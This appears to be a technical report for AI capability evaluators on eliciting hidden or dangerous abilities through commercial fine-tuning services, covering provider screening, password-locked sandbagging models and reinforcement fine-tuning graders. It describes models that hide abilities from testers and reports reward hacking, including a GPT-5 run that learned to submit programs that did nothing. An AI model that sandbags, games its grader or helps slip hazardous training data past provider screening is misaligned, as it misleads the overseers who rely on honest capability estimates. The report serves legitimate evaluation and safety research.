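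When the goal is only to teach a format, harmless examples should work almost as well as hazardous ones. Suppose the hacking test requires the model to run commands through an unusual tool and submit its answer in a fixed layout. The evaluator can teach both with tasks about fixing a broken printer driver. OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for teaching formats, and a file of harmless tasks has the best chance of passing the provider's screening. However, Microsoft warns that a model trained on narrow data can lose some of its general knowledge, and gives the example of a model trained only on sports that struggles with other topics. A few hundred printer problems could in principle make the model slightly worse at hacking. To check for this, the evaluator can run the original model on the same test and compare the two versions' answers on tasks where neither had trouble with the format.

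Specialist knowledge is harder to replace. If the model fails because it doesn't know how a certain kind of industrial controller works, only examples that explain that controller would help. Deletion also tends to change the difficulty of the training set. Of the 300 hacking tasks, the provider is more likely to object to those with complete, working attacks than to beginners' exercises. The remaining tasks would be easier on average than the test, and a model trained on them may learn to give beginners' answers.

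How much the loss of specialist knowledge matters is debatable. A few hundred examples teach a model little about a large subject, even if experts write them, and most evaluators are trying to bring out what the model already knows. Someone who stole the weights could train on far more examples, without any screening. An evaluator who wants to know what a thief could do with the model therefore misses something important, but a small fine-tuning job could not have revealed most of it even without screening.

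A model may also be able to do a task but conceal that ability. An experiment with password-locked models suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data may reveal hidden abilities better than one might expect.

### How few examples unlocked a hidden ability

Known natural cases of hidden ability are rare, so Greenblatt and colleagues created their own by training each model to imitate a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B, unless it was given a password. Because the researchers knew how well each model did with the password, they could compare their estimate of its ability with the correct answer, which evaluators can never do in practice.

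The four main tasks were writing code (3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve), solving mathematics problems (a set of 12,500), explaining what was wrong with a piece of faulty code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for the code-writing and mathematics tasks, so the locked models learned from answers in another model's style. This is closer to an evaluator's position than training the models on their own best work would be.

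On every task except MMLU, training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. For code and mathematics, the fine-tuned models came close to their performance with the password. On the code-explanation task they improved quickly but stayed well below that level, probably because the researchers had used reinforcement learning to produce the hidden ability, and imitating written explanations could not fully recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed far more examples because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which contains little information and is easy to memorise, whereas a worked solution shows the model in detail how to behave.

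OpenAI's minimum of ten examples is more than twice the number needed to unlock most of the hidden coding ability. An evaluator with the same kind of problem could still succeed if the provider's screen rejected 290 of their 300 tasks, as long as the remaining ten were good enough.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own ability. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakness limits what anyone can conclude from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous biological and hacking abilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The same problem applies to an evaluator who replaces rejected expert answers with whatever a public chatbot will write.

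For the screening problem, the more important result is how far the unlocking spread. The researchers trained models on 512 demonstrations from a single area and then tested them on the rest. In mathematics, training on one branch or one level of difficulty restored performance across all of them. On MMLU, training on one subject usually worked as well as training on examples from every subject, but results varied by subject. The researchers also locked a single model on both code and mathematics and found that training on one helped with the other. The results with a separate password for each area are less impressive because those locks were weaker from the start.

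If real models behave like this, screening would barely hinder evaluators looking for hidden abilities. They could train a model on ordinary chemistry, which no provider should object to, and also recover its hidden ability in dangerous chemistry.

### Does it work for dangerous tasks?

A harmless substitute is most likely to work when the model underperforms across a whole field, and least likely when it hides only the dangerous part. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking spread between subjects, but they had locked those subjects together. They also tried training on a subject that had played no part in the locking, and reported that this "isn't very effective". Demonstrations from tasks that the models were not sandbagging also did nothing in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. A model that sandbags strategically would probably hide its hacking ability but not its knowledge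 of chemistry, so ordinary chemistry examples would have nothing to unlock.

The locked models also gave poor answers rather than refusing. A public model asked about nerve agents may refuse as well as perform below its ability, and training on harmless examples would leave the refusal in place even if it unlocked the model's knowledge.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether more deeply hidden capabilities are harder to recover, using tiny models that had to apply a chain of simple functions to a row of numbers. Some models had learned the task properly before being locked, while others had been locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small, which mostly supports the main result. However, a control test suggests that some of the locks were fragile. Training the locked models on answers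 from the weak model they were already imitating should have had no effect, but it slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks.

The researchers give other reasons a natural case could be harder. They trained the hidden ability into the model shortly before locking it, so it may have been unusually easy to elicit. A real model's underperformance could depend on context in a much more complicated way than a password lock does. They also did not consider a developer who deliberately makes a model resist fine-tuning to fool auditors.

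A later paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), includes tests on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam about knowledge that could help someone build or use weapons. Grafting, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers, recovered hidden scores on the exam about as well as fine-tuning did. An alteration worked out from grade-school science questions could also recover hidden scores in hazardous biology. This is the most direct support so far for using harmless substitutes.

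Grafting isn't fine-tuning, and it requires access to the model's internal activity, which a commercial service wouldn't allow. It also requires about 40 recorded pairs of honest and sandbagging behaviour. For the password-locked models, the researchers got the honest examples by using the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The alteration did not carry over from one kind of lock to another. WMDP tests whether a model can pick the right answer out of a list, not whether it can guide somebody through a laboratory procedure.

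The finding that correct demonstrations work has held up on locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), published in November, still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method and a strong one, able to recover hidden ability from a small number of correct demonstrations. In its experiments, every method that needed examples drew them from a set of 400 MMLU questions. Those questions came from the same exam as the test, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a provider rejected them and the evaluator had to use other material.

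Finding weaknesses in software is a more realistic task, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes several models that find them and then fail to report them. One has an ordinary password lock. The researchers trained another against the methods that testers would use on it, rewarding it when those methods failed to reveal what it was hiding. A third combines a password detector with a separate classifier that distinguishes easy samples from hard ones, and the researchers present it as an example of a model that is "maximally robust to training-based elicitation". Nobody has shown that a commercial model works like this, but if one did, its score could stay low after fine-tuning even if the provider had accepted all the evaluator's examples.

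## Running supervised training with few settings

Once the provider accepts the training file, the evaluator has to choose settings for the run. The table compares the three settings that OpenAI offers with those that Google Cloud's *Tuning API* lists for Gemini models, both as of late August 2026. Google lists an adapter size instead of a batch size.

| Setting | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | Evaluator who holds the weights |
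|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch size | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Learning rate | Multiplier only | Multiplier only | Exact value, and how it changes during the run |
| Adapter size | Not listed | 1, 4, 8 or 16 | Any |
| Training all the weights | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Optimiser and loss formula | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Checkpoints | Last three epochs | One per epoch, or only the last | As many as they can store |

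The adapter sizes Google Cloud allows depend on the model. In December 2025, the maximum was 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 8 for the larger 2.5 Pro. The August list includes a warning that some models don't support every parameter, so an evaluator should check the range for the exact model.

### What the missing settings are for

An evaluator would train all of a model's weights mainly to teach it a large amount of new material. Google offers this for some open models on the same cloud platform, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* states that training all the weights has "higher quality potential" than training an adapter. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't specify whether its service trains all the weights or an adapter. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) noted the same omission two years earlier.

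If evaluators could set an exact learning rate, they could start from a value that worked on a similar open model. A multiplier of 2 only doubles a base rate they can't see. They can still try several multipliers and keep the best, but this takes some extra runs.

An evaluator would probably gain little from being able to choose the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the standard optimiser with a newer one, Muon, on an open model of eight billion weights. Muon reached a slightly lower loss, but the trained models did their tasks about equally well. All three researchers work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, and their data came from four customers' tasks.

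Custom losses and general training data help reduce forgetting, the tendency of a model trained on one task to get worse at others. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one customer's task for eight epochs, scores on the other customers' tasks fell by between 0.05 and 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forgetting can cost an evaluator the benefit of fine-tuning, because a model might learn to use the hacking test's tools but lose some of the general ability to follow instructions that the test also requires.

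One common remedy for forgetting is to mix in data like that of the original training. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) call this "replaying" in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Customers can add general examples of their own to the training file, but they don't have the developer's original data. Another remedy is a loss that penalises changes likely to damage old abilities, but commercial customers can't add one. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty preserved about four percentage points of performance that an ordinary adapter lost.

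More checkpoints would let the evaluator recover the best version of the model from a run. If a model begins to memorise its examples after the second of ten epochs, OpenAI will have deleted that checkpoint by the end of the run. The evaluator can run the job again with two epochs, or train in stages, because OpenAI accepts a previously fine-tuned model as the starting point for a new job. Both options take more time and money than using a saved checkpoint.

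### How much an adapter can learn

The rank of an adapter is the number of columns in B and of rows in A in the formula W + BA. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W, a rank-8 adapter has 2 × 8 × 8,192 = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.2% of the 67 million in W. Google's "adapter size" is probably this rank, but Google documents only that the setting influences the number of trainable parameters.

Even the smallest adapter has enough room for what a small training file can teach. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites research in which models stored about 2 bits of information per weight. It estimates that a typical training set holds at most about 1 bit per token (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). If each solution to the evaluator's 300 hacking tasks is 2,000 tokens long, the file holds at most about 600,000 bits. A rank-1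 adapter, the smallest size, on an open model of eight billion weights has about 3 million trainable numbers, which can store about 6 million bits, or ten times that maximum.

By the same arithmetic, though, a large library of 20 billion tokens holds up to 20 billion bits, about 200 times what a rank-16 adapter on that model could store. These figures are rough because the estimate of 2 bits per weight comes from artificial data and very long training.

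### Adapters compared with full training

Experiments broadly agree with this estimate. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model, on programming and mathematics. With up to 20 billion tokens of raw code, full training scored 26.3% on 164 programming problems, and the best adapter, at rank 256, scored 22.4%. The gap was wider with raw mathematical text, at 29.3% against 20.3% on a test of grade-school problems.

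When trained on about 100,000 programming questions and answers instead of raw code, the rank-256 adapter matched full training, with both scoring just under 50%. A rank-16 adapter reached only 35.8% after four epochs. Rank 16 is the highest Google allows, if its "adapter size" means rank. The programming data set had 73 million tokens, though, more than a hundred times as many as the 300 hacking tasks.

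Thinking Machines later found that adapters match full training on small and medium-sized data sets if they cover all the model's layers and have enough capacity to hold the information in the data. A commercial customer can estimate whether the capacity is enough but can't check the layers, because neither OpenAI nor Google says which ones it trains. Thinking Machines measured success by the loss, which doesn't always match the quality of a model's answers.

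In their main comparison, O'Neill and colleagues tested full training against adapters on models of up to 32 billion weights. Full training reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but a rank-64 adapter typically achieved 98% of full training's improvement. In a smaller set of runs where they judged the models' answers, the adapters did as well as full training or better. Cutting the rank to 8 or 16 raised the loss by at most 0.010, so the model gave each correct token about 1% less probability. Those runs used 5,000 examples, many more than most evaluators have.

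A poorly chosen learning rate can reduce performance more than using an adapter instead of full training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full training beat adapters by about two points. A later search found that the adapter's learning rate had been four times too high, which had lowered its score by 3.4 points, more than the gap between the two methods. A similar error had lowered full training's score by only 0.2 points.

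A learning rate that is too high can also ruin a run completely. Of the 1,008 runs that O'Neill and colleagues planned for their main comparison, 38 failed to improve on the untrained model. All 38 were adapter runs at the highest learning rate, three times the best one. An evaluator who raises the multiplier from 1 to 3 could therefore ruin a run that would have worked.

Batch size seems to matter less than learning rate, so Google's customers probably lose little by not being able to set batch size. In an example from *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) that used a variant of LoRA, changing only the batch size at a poor learning rate gave a best score of 16.1%, while changing the learning rate gave about 20.6% at any of the three batch sizes.

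### FineTuneBench and the teaching of new facts

*FineTuneBench* tested how well commercial fine-tuning services could teach models new information. In late 2024, Wu and colleagues used the services to train three OpenAI models and two Gemini models. They made four data sets, covering recent news, invented people, changes to medical guidelines and renamed functions in a programming library. For each new fact, they trained the model on a question and its answer for up to 30 epochs at the default learning rate. Then they asked the model the same question and a different one that depended on the same fact.

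The second question is the better test of learning. A model trained to answer that an invented person called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds should also be able to answer whether Zihipel weighs more than 150 pounds. The table shows each model's highest percentage of correct answers across different numbers of epochs.

| Model | News, original question | News, reworded | Invented people, reworded | Medical case | Code using the new name |
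|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 98 | 89 | 54 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 66 | 35 | 36 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 56 | 19 | 30 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 0 |

The OpenAI models memorised nearly all the news and the facts about the invented people but often couldn't use what they had memorised. For example, most of them were no better at comparing two invented people's weights after training than before. They also gave memorised answers to questions where those answers no longer applied. One model learned that the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 was 103 degrees, and gave the same answer when Wu and colleagues changed the year to 2030.

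GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini on every reworded question in the table. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models memorise new information more easily, but the default settings may instead have suited the smaller model better. Either way, a low score after fine-tuning did not reliably indicate that a model was less capable.

The Gemini results are the clearest warning for evaluators. Neither model could repeat more than 6% of the news or the facts about invented people that it had seen up to 30 times in training. When asked about the invented people, the models mostly still answered that no such person was known. Even the smallest adapter could easily hold a few hundred short answers, so the models almost certainly had enough capacity. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's training was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to refuse such questions. They tried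 other learning rates and batch sizes on a small scale and saw no clear improvement, but they kept the default adapter size throughout.

All five models are now old, and it is unclear whether Google's service for Gemini 3 has the same problem. The study also had no comparison with full control over training, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the commercial settings. Some of the difficulty comes from supervised fine-tuning itself. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models learn new facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know, and that they make things up more often after learning the new facts. In *KORE* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, even models with all their weights trained used the new knowledge poorly, despite a very low loss.

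More recent work gives some reason for optimism about adapters. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated an open one-billion-parameter model with newer knowledge. The smallest adapters did slightly worse than full training, and the larger ones matched it.

### Which tasks suffer most

Limited settings probably do little harm when the evaluator wants to teach the model a format or how to use a tool, because a few dozen good examples are enough to teach such a small change in behaviour. The same should usually hold for willingness to answer, since Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden ability with a single demonstration. Training can fail here, as it did with the Gemini models that kept refusing, but an evaluator who reads the answers will notice.

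Large bodies of knowledge are harder to teach a model. To make a model an expert on industrial controllers, an evaluator might want to train all of the model's weights on thousands of manuals, mixing in general text to prevent forgetting. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, adapters did worst in this kind of training.

Performance on long tasks may suffer too, although direct evidence is lacking. A small drop in reliability that hardly affects the score on a short test could make the score on a long one much lower, because every step is another chance to fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps in a row about 61% of the time, compared with about 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

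In December 2025, Google Cloud advised customers to turn a reasoning model's thinking off, or down to its lowest level, after supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns to give answers like those in the training data without thinking first. Turning thinking off saves money when the task is sorting customer emails, but the model may need to think to carry out a 50-step attack. O'Neill and colleagues list as an open question how training on examples without reasoning affects reasoning models. An evaluator should test the fine-tuned model with thinking both on and off, and compare both scores with the original model's.

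### Telling a failed run from a missing ability

Suppose the original model completes 20% of the hacking test and the fine-tuned model completes 21%. The model may be close to its limit, the learning rate may have been too low to change anything, or forgetting may have cancelled out what the model learned. The final score looks the same in each case, so the evaluator needs other measurements to tell them apart.

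The easiest check is to ask the model the questions it was trained on. If it can't answer them, as the Gemini models couldn't, the training failed and the evaluator can learn almost nothing about the effect of fine-tuning from the test score. The evaluator can also add a harmless made-up habit to the training answers, such as ending each one with a particular word. A model that picks up the habit has at least responded to the training, although harder lessons may need different settings.

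| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't answer its training questions | Training too weak | A higher learning-rate multiplier, then more epochs |
| The loss jumps, or ends well above its lowest point | Learning rate too high | A multiplier about a third as large |
| Training questions right, reworded ones wrong | Memorisation | More varied examples, fewer epochs |
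| Held-back tasks improve, but the real test doesn't | Examples too unlike the test | Examples closer to the test |
| Unrelated tests get worse | Forgetting | Fewer epochs, a lower multiplier, some general examples |
| Training works, but held-back tasks stay flat at every setting | Possibly a missing ability | Better demonstrations, or another method |

For each checkpoint, OpenAI reports the loss on held-back examples and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. Comparing the loss is a good way to choose between learning rates. When O'Neill and colleagues compared runs that used the same model, data and type of training, those with lower loss generally gave better answers.

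The loss is less useful for choosing the number of epochs. In the same study, with 5,000 examples, the held-out loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, while the quality of the answers stayed the same or improved through eight. An evaluator who stopped at the lowest loss might discard a better model. They should test every checkpoint they can get on held-out tasks, and also run a general test to catch forgetting. New examples are better than extra epochs if they are available, since in every comparison doubling the data lowered the loss more than repeating it did. An evaluator will have fewer examples to add if the provider's screening removed most of their file.

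An evaluator can catch most bad learning rates with a small sweep, meaning a few runs that differ in one setting. With 300 tasks, they could train on 240 and hold back 60. They could do three runs, with learning rate multipliers of 0.3, 1 and 3. At a batch size of 8 and two epochs, each run would make 60 updates. If the highest or lowest multiplier gives the best result, they should try a more extreme one in that direction. The default may well be too low for such a short job, because Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence that adapters need a learning rate about 1.5 times as high in runs of under roughly 100 updates as in longer runs. The evaluator can then repeat the best run with four and eight epochs.

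Evaluators should choose the settings using the 60 held-back tasks and save the real test for the end. Otherwise the best of six runs will look better than it is, because its score is partly luck. With only 60 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a five-point difference between two runs is weak evidence that one is better. Where the service allows it, repeating the best run with a different random seed shows how much the result varies by chance.

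## Using reinforcement fine-tuning with the provider's graders

With reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the evaluator does not have to write solutions for the model to copy. For the 300 hacking tasks, they could hide a secret string on each target machine and reward the model for reporting it.

OpenAI has ended its RFT service, but Microsoft still runs a nearly identical one for existing customers, so most of OpenAI's restrictions apply there.

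### How the loop works

For each prompt in the training file, the model writes several answers, and the grader usually scores each one between 0 and 1. OpenAI calls the change in weights that follows a policy-gradient update but doesn't publish its formula. In a common version of the method, each answer pushes the weights by

(score − average score for that prompt) × gradient of the answer's log-probability

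If the model attempts one hacking task four times and succeeds once, the average score is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This fits OpenAI's advice that RFT is useless for a model that always gets the minimum or maximum score.

RFT uses far more compute than supervised training. In a real job whose log OpenAI published, the model wrote about 500 answers in one training step, averaging 3,300 reasoning tokens each. The step took 12 minutes, and the job had 20 steps. Customers have little control over this process. Microsoft adds four settings to those for supervised training: how hard the model reasons, how much compute goes into exploration, how often the service tests the model, and how many samples it uses for each test. None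 of them directly sets the number of attempts per prompt.

### The graders a customer can choose

OpenAI's *Graders* describes five types. The limits below date from August 2026, and Microsoft's were much the same in June.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | 1 if the answer equals or contains a reference text, otherwise 0 | No partial credit |
| Text similarity | Closeness to a reference text | Measures wording; the option that compares meaning isn't available for training |
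| Model-based | Another model scores the answer by written instructions | Nine permitted models, none newer than April 2025 |
| Customer's Python code | Whatever the code computes | No network, 2 minutes, 2 GB of memory, 256 kB of code, a fixed list of packages |
| Combination | A formula over several scores | Basic arithmetic and a few functions; no combination inside another |

Text matching is enough when the answer is short and certain, like the secret string. Code can check more complicated answers. The permitted packages include tools for chemistry and biology, so a grader could test whether a proposed molecule has specific properties. The grader couldn't test the model's exploit on a practice server, because its code has no network access.

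Open-ended answers usually need a model-based grader, which can also help with simple answers. In an OpenAI test on financial questions, staff used one to grade numbers because a strict comparison would have rejected correct answers with different units or rounding. However, the grader may refuse to assess answers on dangerous subjects. OpenAI gives a score of 0 to any grader output that isn't a number, so a grader that refused to assess a correct answer about nerve agents could train the model to avoid correct answers.

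The permitted grading models are also old. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could use three GPT-4.1 models as graders, although its June documentation still listed only GPT-4o and o3-mini. An evaluator training GPT-5 would therefore have to use an older model as the grader, which might miss errors or fail to recognise an unusual but correct solution. OpenAI suggests first testing a model-based grader on answers that human experts have ranked.

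### Training a model to act over many steps

Most tests of hacking or autonomous work require a series of actions rather than a single answer. The model runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, perhaps 50 times, and only the final state of the target machine shows whether it succeeded. To train on such a task, the model has to act in a live environment, and the reward comes after the last step.

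In OpenAI's standard service, a grader could score the tool call a model proposed, but the model never received a result from the tool. It could therefore learn to write a plausible first command, but not to recover when that command failed.

In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk that InfoQ (2025) covered, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team gave this limit as the reason for building a separate version for agents (models that use tools to complete a task).

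In the agent version, the customer hosts the tools on their own servers and the model calls them during training. According to AI Engineer, a developer conference, these servers had to be publicly reachable. OpenAI gives every attempt its own identifier, so the customer can track what the model did and use that record in the final grade. The customer's server can also do the grading, which removes the limits on Python code. For the hacking tasks, that server could inspect the target machine directly.

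The customer has to build most of the environment. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, gave each attempt its own virtual machine and copy of the code so that attempts couldn't interfere with each other. An evaluator would need a fresh copy of the target network for every attempt, possibly hundreds per training step. Hang said that customers sometimes use imitation tools when the real ones are unsafe. He thought these worked well for teaching a model to write correct tool calls, but much less well for teaching it to reason about the results, which is most of the work in hacking.

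### OpenAI's service compared with Microsoft's

OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced custom tools and graders in October as part of a private GPT-5 beta that the company was refining with dozens of customers. OpenAI's public documentation never went beyond o4-mini. In December, *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (Frame, 2025) announced Microsoft's private preview of the same idea for o4-mini and GPT-5. The detailed terms come from a February 2026 copy of Microsoft's proposed guide, *Agentic Reinforcement fine-tuning*, and may have changed since.

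| | OpenAI's o4-mini service | Microsoft's tool-calling preview |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o4-mini | o4-mini and GPT-5 |
| Access | Open to anyone at launch; closed to new users in May 2026 | By application |
| Live tools during training | No | Yes, on the customer's servers |
| Grading on the customer's server | No | Yes |
| Time limit | 2 minutes for grading code | 10 minutes for each tool call or grade |
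| Data limit for tools | Not applicable | 1 MB in, 1 MB out |
| Date of terms | August 2026 | February 2026 |

Microsoft's version is much closer to what an evaluator of hacking ability needs, but its limits could still cause problems. The example job stops each attempt after ten steps, and the guide doesn't give the maximum. A network scan that takes longer than ten minutes would time out unless the evaluator redesigned the tool so the model could start the scan and check back later, which uses more steps. If a tool server keeps failing, Microsoft retries three times and then discards the whole attempt. An attack that crashes the evaluator's server could therefore be missing from the training data, even if it was the most effective attack the model produced.

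Microsoft also said it would not approve looser content filters or abuse monitoring for any subscription in the preview. An evaluator with approval for looser filters elsewhere would still have to train and test the agent under the standard filters, which may block some of the agent's hacking.

It is unclear how much of this has left preview. When GPT-5 RFT did so in May, Microsoft (2026) didn't mention tool calling. Microsoft's June documentation described access to GPT-5 as "by invitation only" and still listed grading on a customer's server as a private preview. An evaluator who gets an invitation should ask whether it covers live tools.

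### When the model never succeeds

OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate on a task can't improve at it through RFT. The service can only reinforce successes that the model happens to produce. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The providers don't publish how many attempts they use per task, so the table uses 16 as an example. It also assumes that all 300 hacking tasks are equally hard.

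| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Tasks out of 300 with a success | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 244 | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 45 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 5 | About 3,000 |

At 0.1%, the model would learn from only about five of the 300 tasks in each pass through the file. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so training usually starts with the easier ones, and what the model learns from them may help with the rest.

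Long tasks often have very low success rates. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 50 steps in a row only about 0.5% of the time. In 16 attempts, it has roughly an 8% chance of at least one success. Such a model may be close to succeeding reliably, but RFT would rarely have a success to reinforce.

The evaluator could give partial credit, such as 0.2 for finding the vulnerable program, 0.5 for getting into the machine and 1 for reading the secret string. Scores then differ between attempts even if none succeeds completely, which is why OpenAI recommends gradual scores. Cosine, another maker of coding agents, instead gave no reward to code that failed its tests, because it didn't want the model to earn points for attractive code that didn't work. It had to use larger batches and more computing to get enough successes.

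An evaluator can measure the starting success rate before paying for a job, but a small test can't distinguish a low rate from zero. If 100 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate 16 attempts would include at least one success 39% of the time.

### Why customers couldn't teach the model first

The usual remedy for a very low success rate is to do supervised training before reinforcement fine-tuning. A few good demonstrations might raise the rate from 0.1% to 5%, which would raise the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 1.6% to 56%. TIMEWELL, a consultancy, recommends this order to companies training agents.

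In 2026, OpenAI's customers couldn't use both supervised training and reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) on the same model. The GPT-4.1 models accepted supervised training but not RFT, and o4-mini accepted RFT but not supervised training. A researcher ran into this problem in the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*. Another user advised them to use supervised training instead, and suggested that OpenAI offered only RFT for reasoning models because it didn't let customers write the reasoning themselves. Microsoft divided its OpenAI models the same way, and access to GPT-5 doesn't help because Microsoft offers only RFT for it.

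This is a serious limitation for evaluators, because the model often almost never completes the tasks they worry about most. Someone with the weights could train the model on 20 expert solutions and then switch to reinforcement learning. A commercial customer can put worked examples in the prompt, or start with easier tasks and move on to harder ones, but neither is certain to raise the success rate enough. Google offers both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it is unclear whether a customer can start a reinforcement job from a model they have already trained on demonstrations.

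### When the model games the grader

RFT rewards whatever the grader measures, which may not be what the evaluator wanted. If the grader checks whether an answer contains the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice exam, a model that writes "A, B, C, D" scores 1 every time, which researchers call reward hacking. Random guessing on a question with four options is also right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. OpenAI suggests rewriting such questions to require open-ended answers.

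When a company called Mako trained GPT-5 to write fast programs for graphics chips, the model learned early in training to call existing code instead of writing its own, or to submit programs that did nothing. Mako's staff read the attempts and found seven kinds of cheating. They then tightened the model-based grader's instructions and added a program that checked whether the submitted code contained what the task required.

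Reward hacking can distort a capability estimate in either direction. If the evaluator reports the reward as the score, the estimate will be too high. But if the model learns to exploit the grader instead of learning the task, it may not develop the ability that a better grader would have brought out, and its score on a test it can't exploit will be too low.

Microsoft advises watching for a gap between the reward on training tasks and the reward on held-back ones. This catches a model that has memorised its tasks, but it can miss cheating, because the same grader scores both sets and a trick that fools it on one will often fool it on the other. OpenAI gives the better advice of comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. For the hacking tasks, the evaluator should hold back some machines and have a person, or a separate program that the model never trained against, confirm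 each break-in.

OpenAI's choice of checkpoints made the problem worse, because it kept the three versions of the model with the highest reward on the held-back tasks. If the model had learned to cheat halfway through, those were probably the versions that cheated most, and an earlier version that didn't cheat might be gone. An evaluator could avoid this by pausing the job early to save a copy, but customers couldn't yet pause GPT-5 jobs in Microsoft's preview.

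### Published gains

Most published results come from OpenAI or its customers. The first six rows of the table are claims from Zi and Hang's talk about the agent version. F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a model picks wrong items or misses right ones.

| Task | Who trained the model | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | OpenAI | Reward on held-back questions rose from 0.53 to 0.65 |
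| Choosing which code files to edit | Cognition | Up about 5 points with 100 examples, 10 points with 1,000 |
| Choosing among 70,000 medical billing codes | Ambience | F1 up 5 points |
| Programs for graphics chips | Mako | About 72% better than the previous best |
| Citing evidence in financial analysis | Rogo | 21% improvement |
| Making slide presentations | Genspark | 88% improvement on the worst cases |
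| Not named | Early testers of standard RFT | 40% improvement, as reported in Neowin's *Microsoft announces major update to model fine-tuning in Azure AI Foundry* |

The results suggest that RFT can produce gains from a few hundred examples or fewer. They probably overstate what a typical customer gets, since a company choosing success stories for a talk has no reason to include failures. Some figures are also hard to interpret. For example, Mako's model wrote three programs for each task and kept the best, so part of the 72% may come from the extra attempts rather than training. None of the named tasks tests a dangerous ability.

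Jesson published a more independent test, *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, for TensorZero, a company that makes tools for this kind of work. RFT improved o4-mini on tasks in a computer terminal and on extracting names from text, but made it worse at customer service. The terminal result is the most relevant to evaluators. Its training data came from only two recorded conversations, with 17 model responses in total, and supervised training on the same conversations made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Breaking a long task into single responses may therefore be a partial substitute for live tools. But Jesson had to compare the two methods on different models, so some of the difference may come from the models.

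### Reading a flat reward curve

A lack of improvement after 20 steps of RFT can have several causes besides the model reaching its limit. The model may never have succeeded, leaving nothing to reinforce. The grader may have rejected correct answers, or the customer's grading code may have crashed, which OpenAI scores as 0. The job may also have been too short.

The provider's measurements can rule out some of these. OpenAI reports how often the grader failed and how often it couldn't read the model's answer, and Microsoft's preview also counts tool errors. A large change in the average amount of reasoning shows that training is affecting the model, even if the reward hasn't moved. The reward on training tasks fluctuates because every step uses different tasks, so the reward on held-back tasks is a better guide, though it can still be noisy. OpenAI's example log included only about 20 held-back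 answers. With pass-or-fail scores near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to hide a substantial gain.

A flat curve is most informative when the model started with a moderate success rate, such as 20%, the grader agreed with human experts, errors were rare, and the held-out set was large. The evaluator can then reasonably conclude that this amount of RFT, with this grader, did little for this model. A second flat curve from a job with more compute would strengthen that conclusion.

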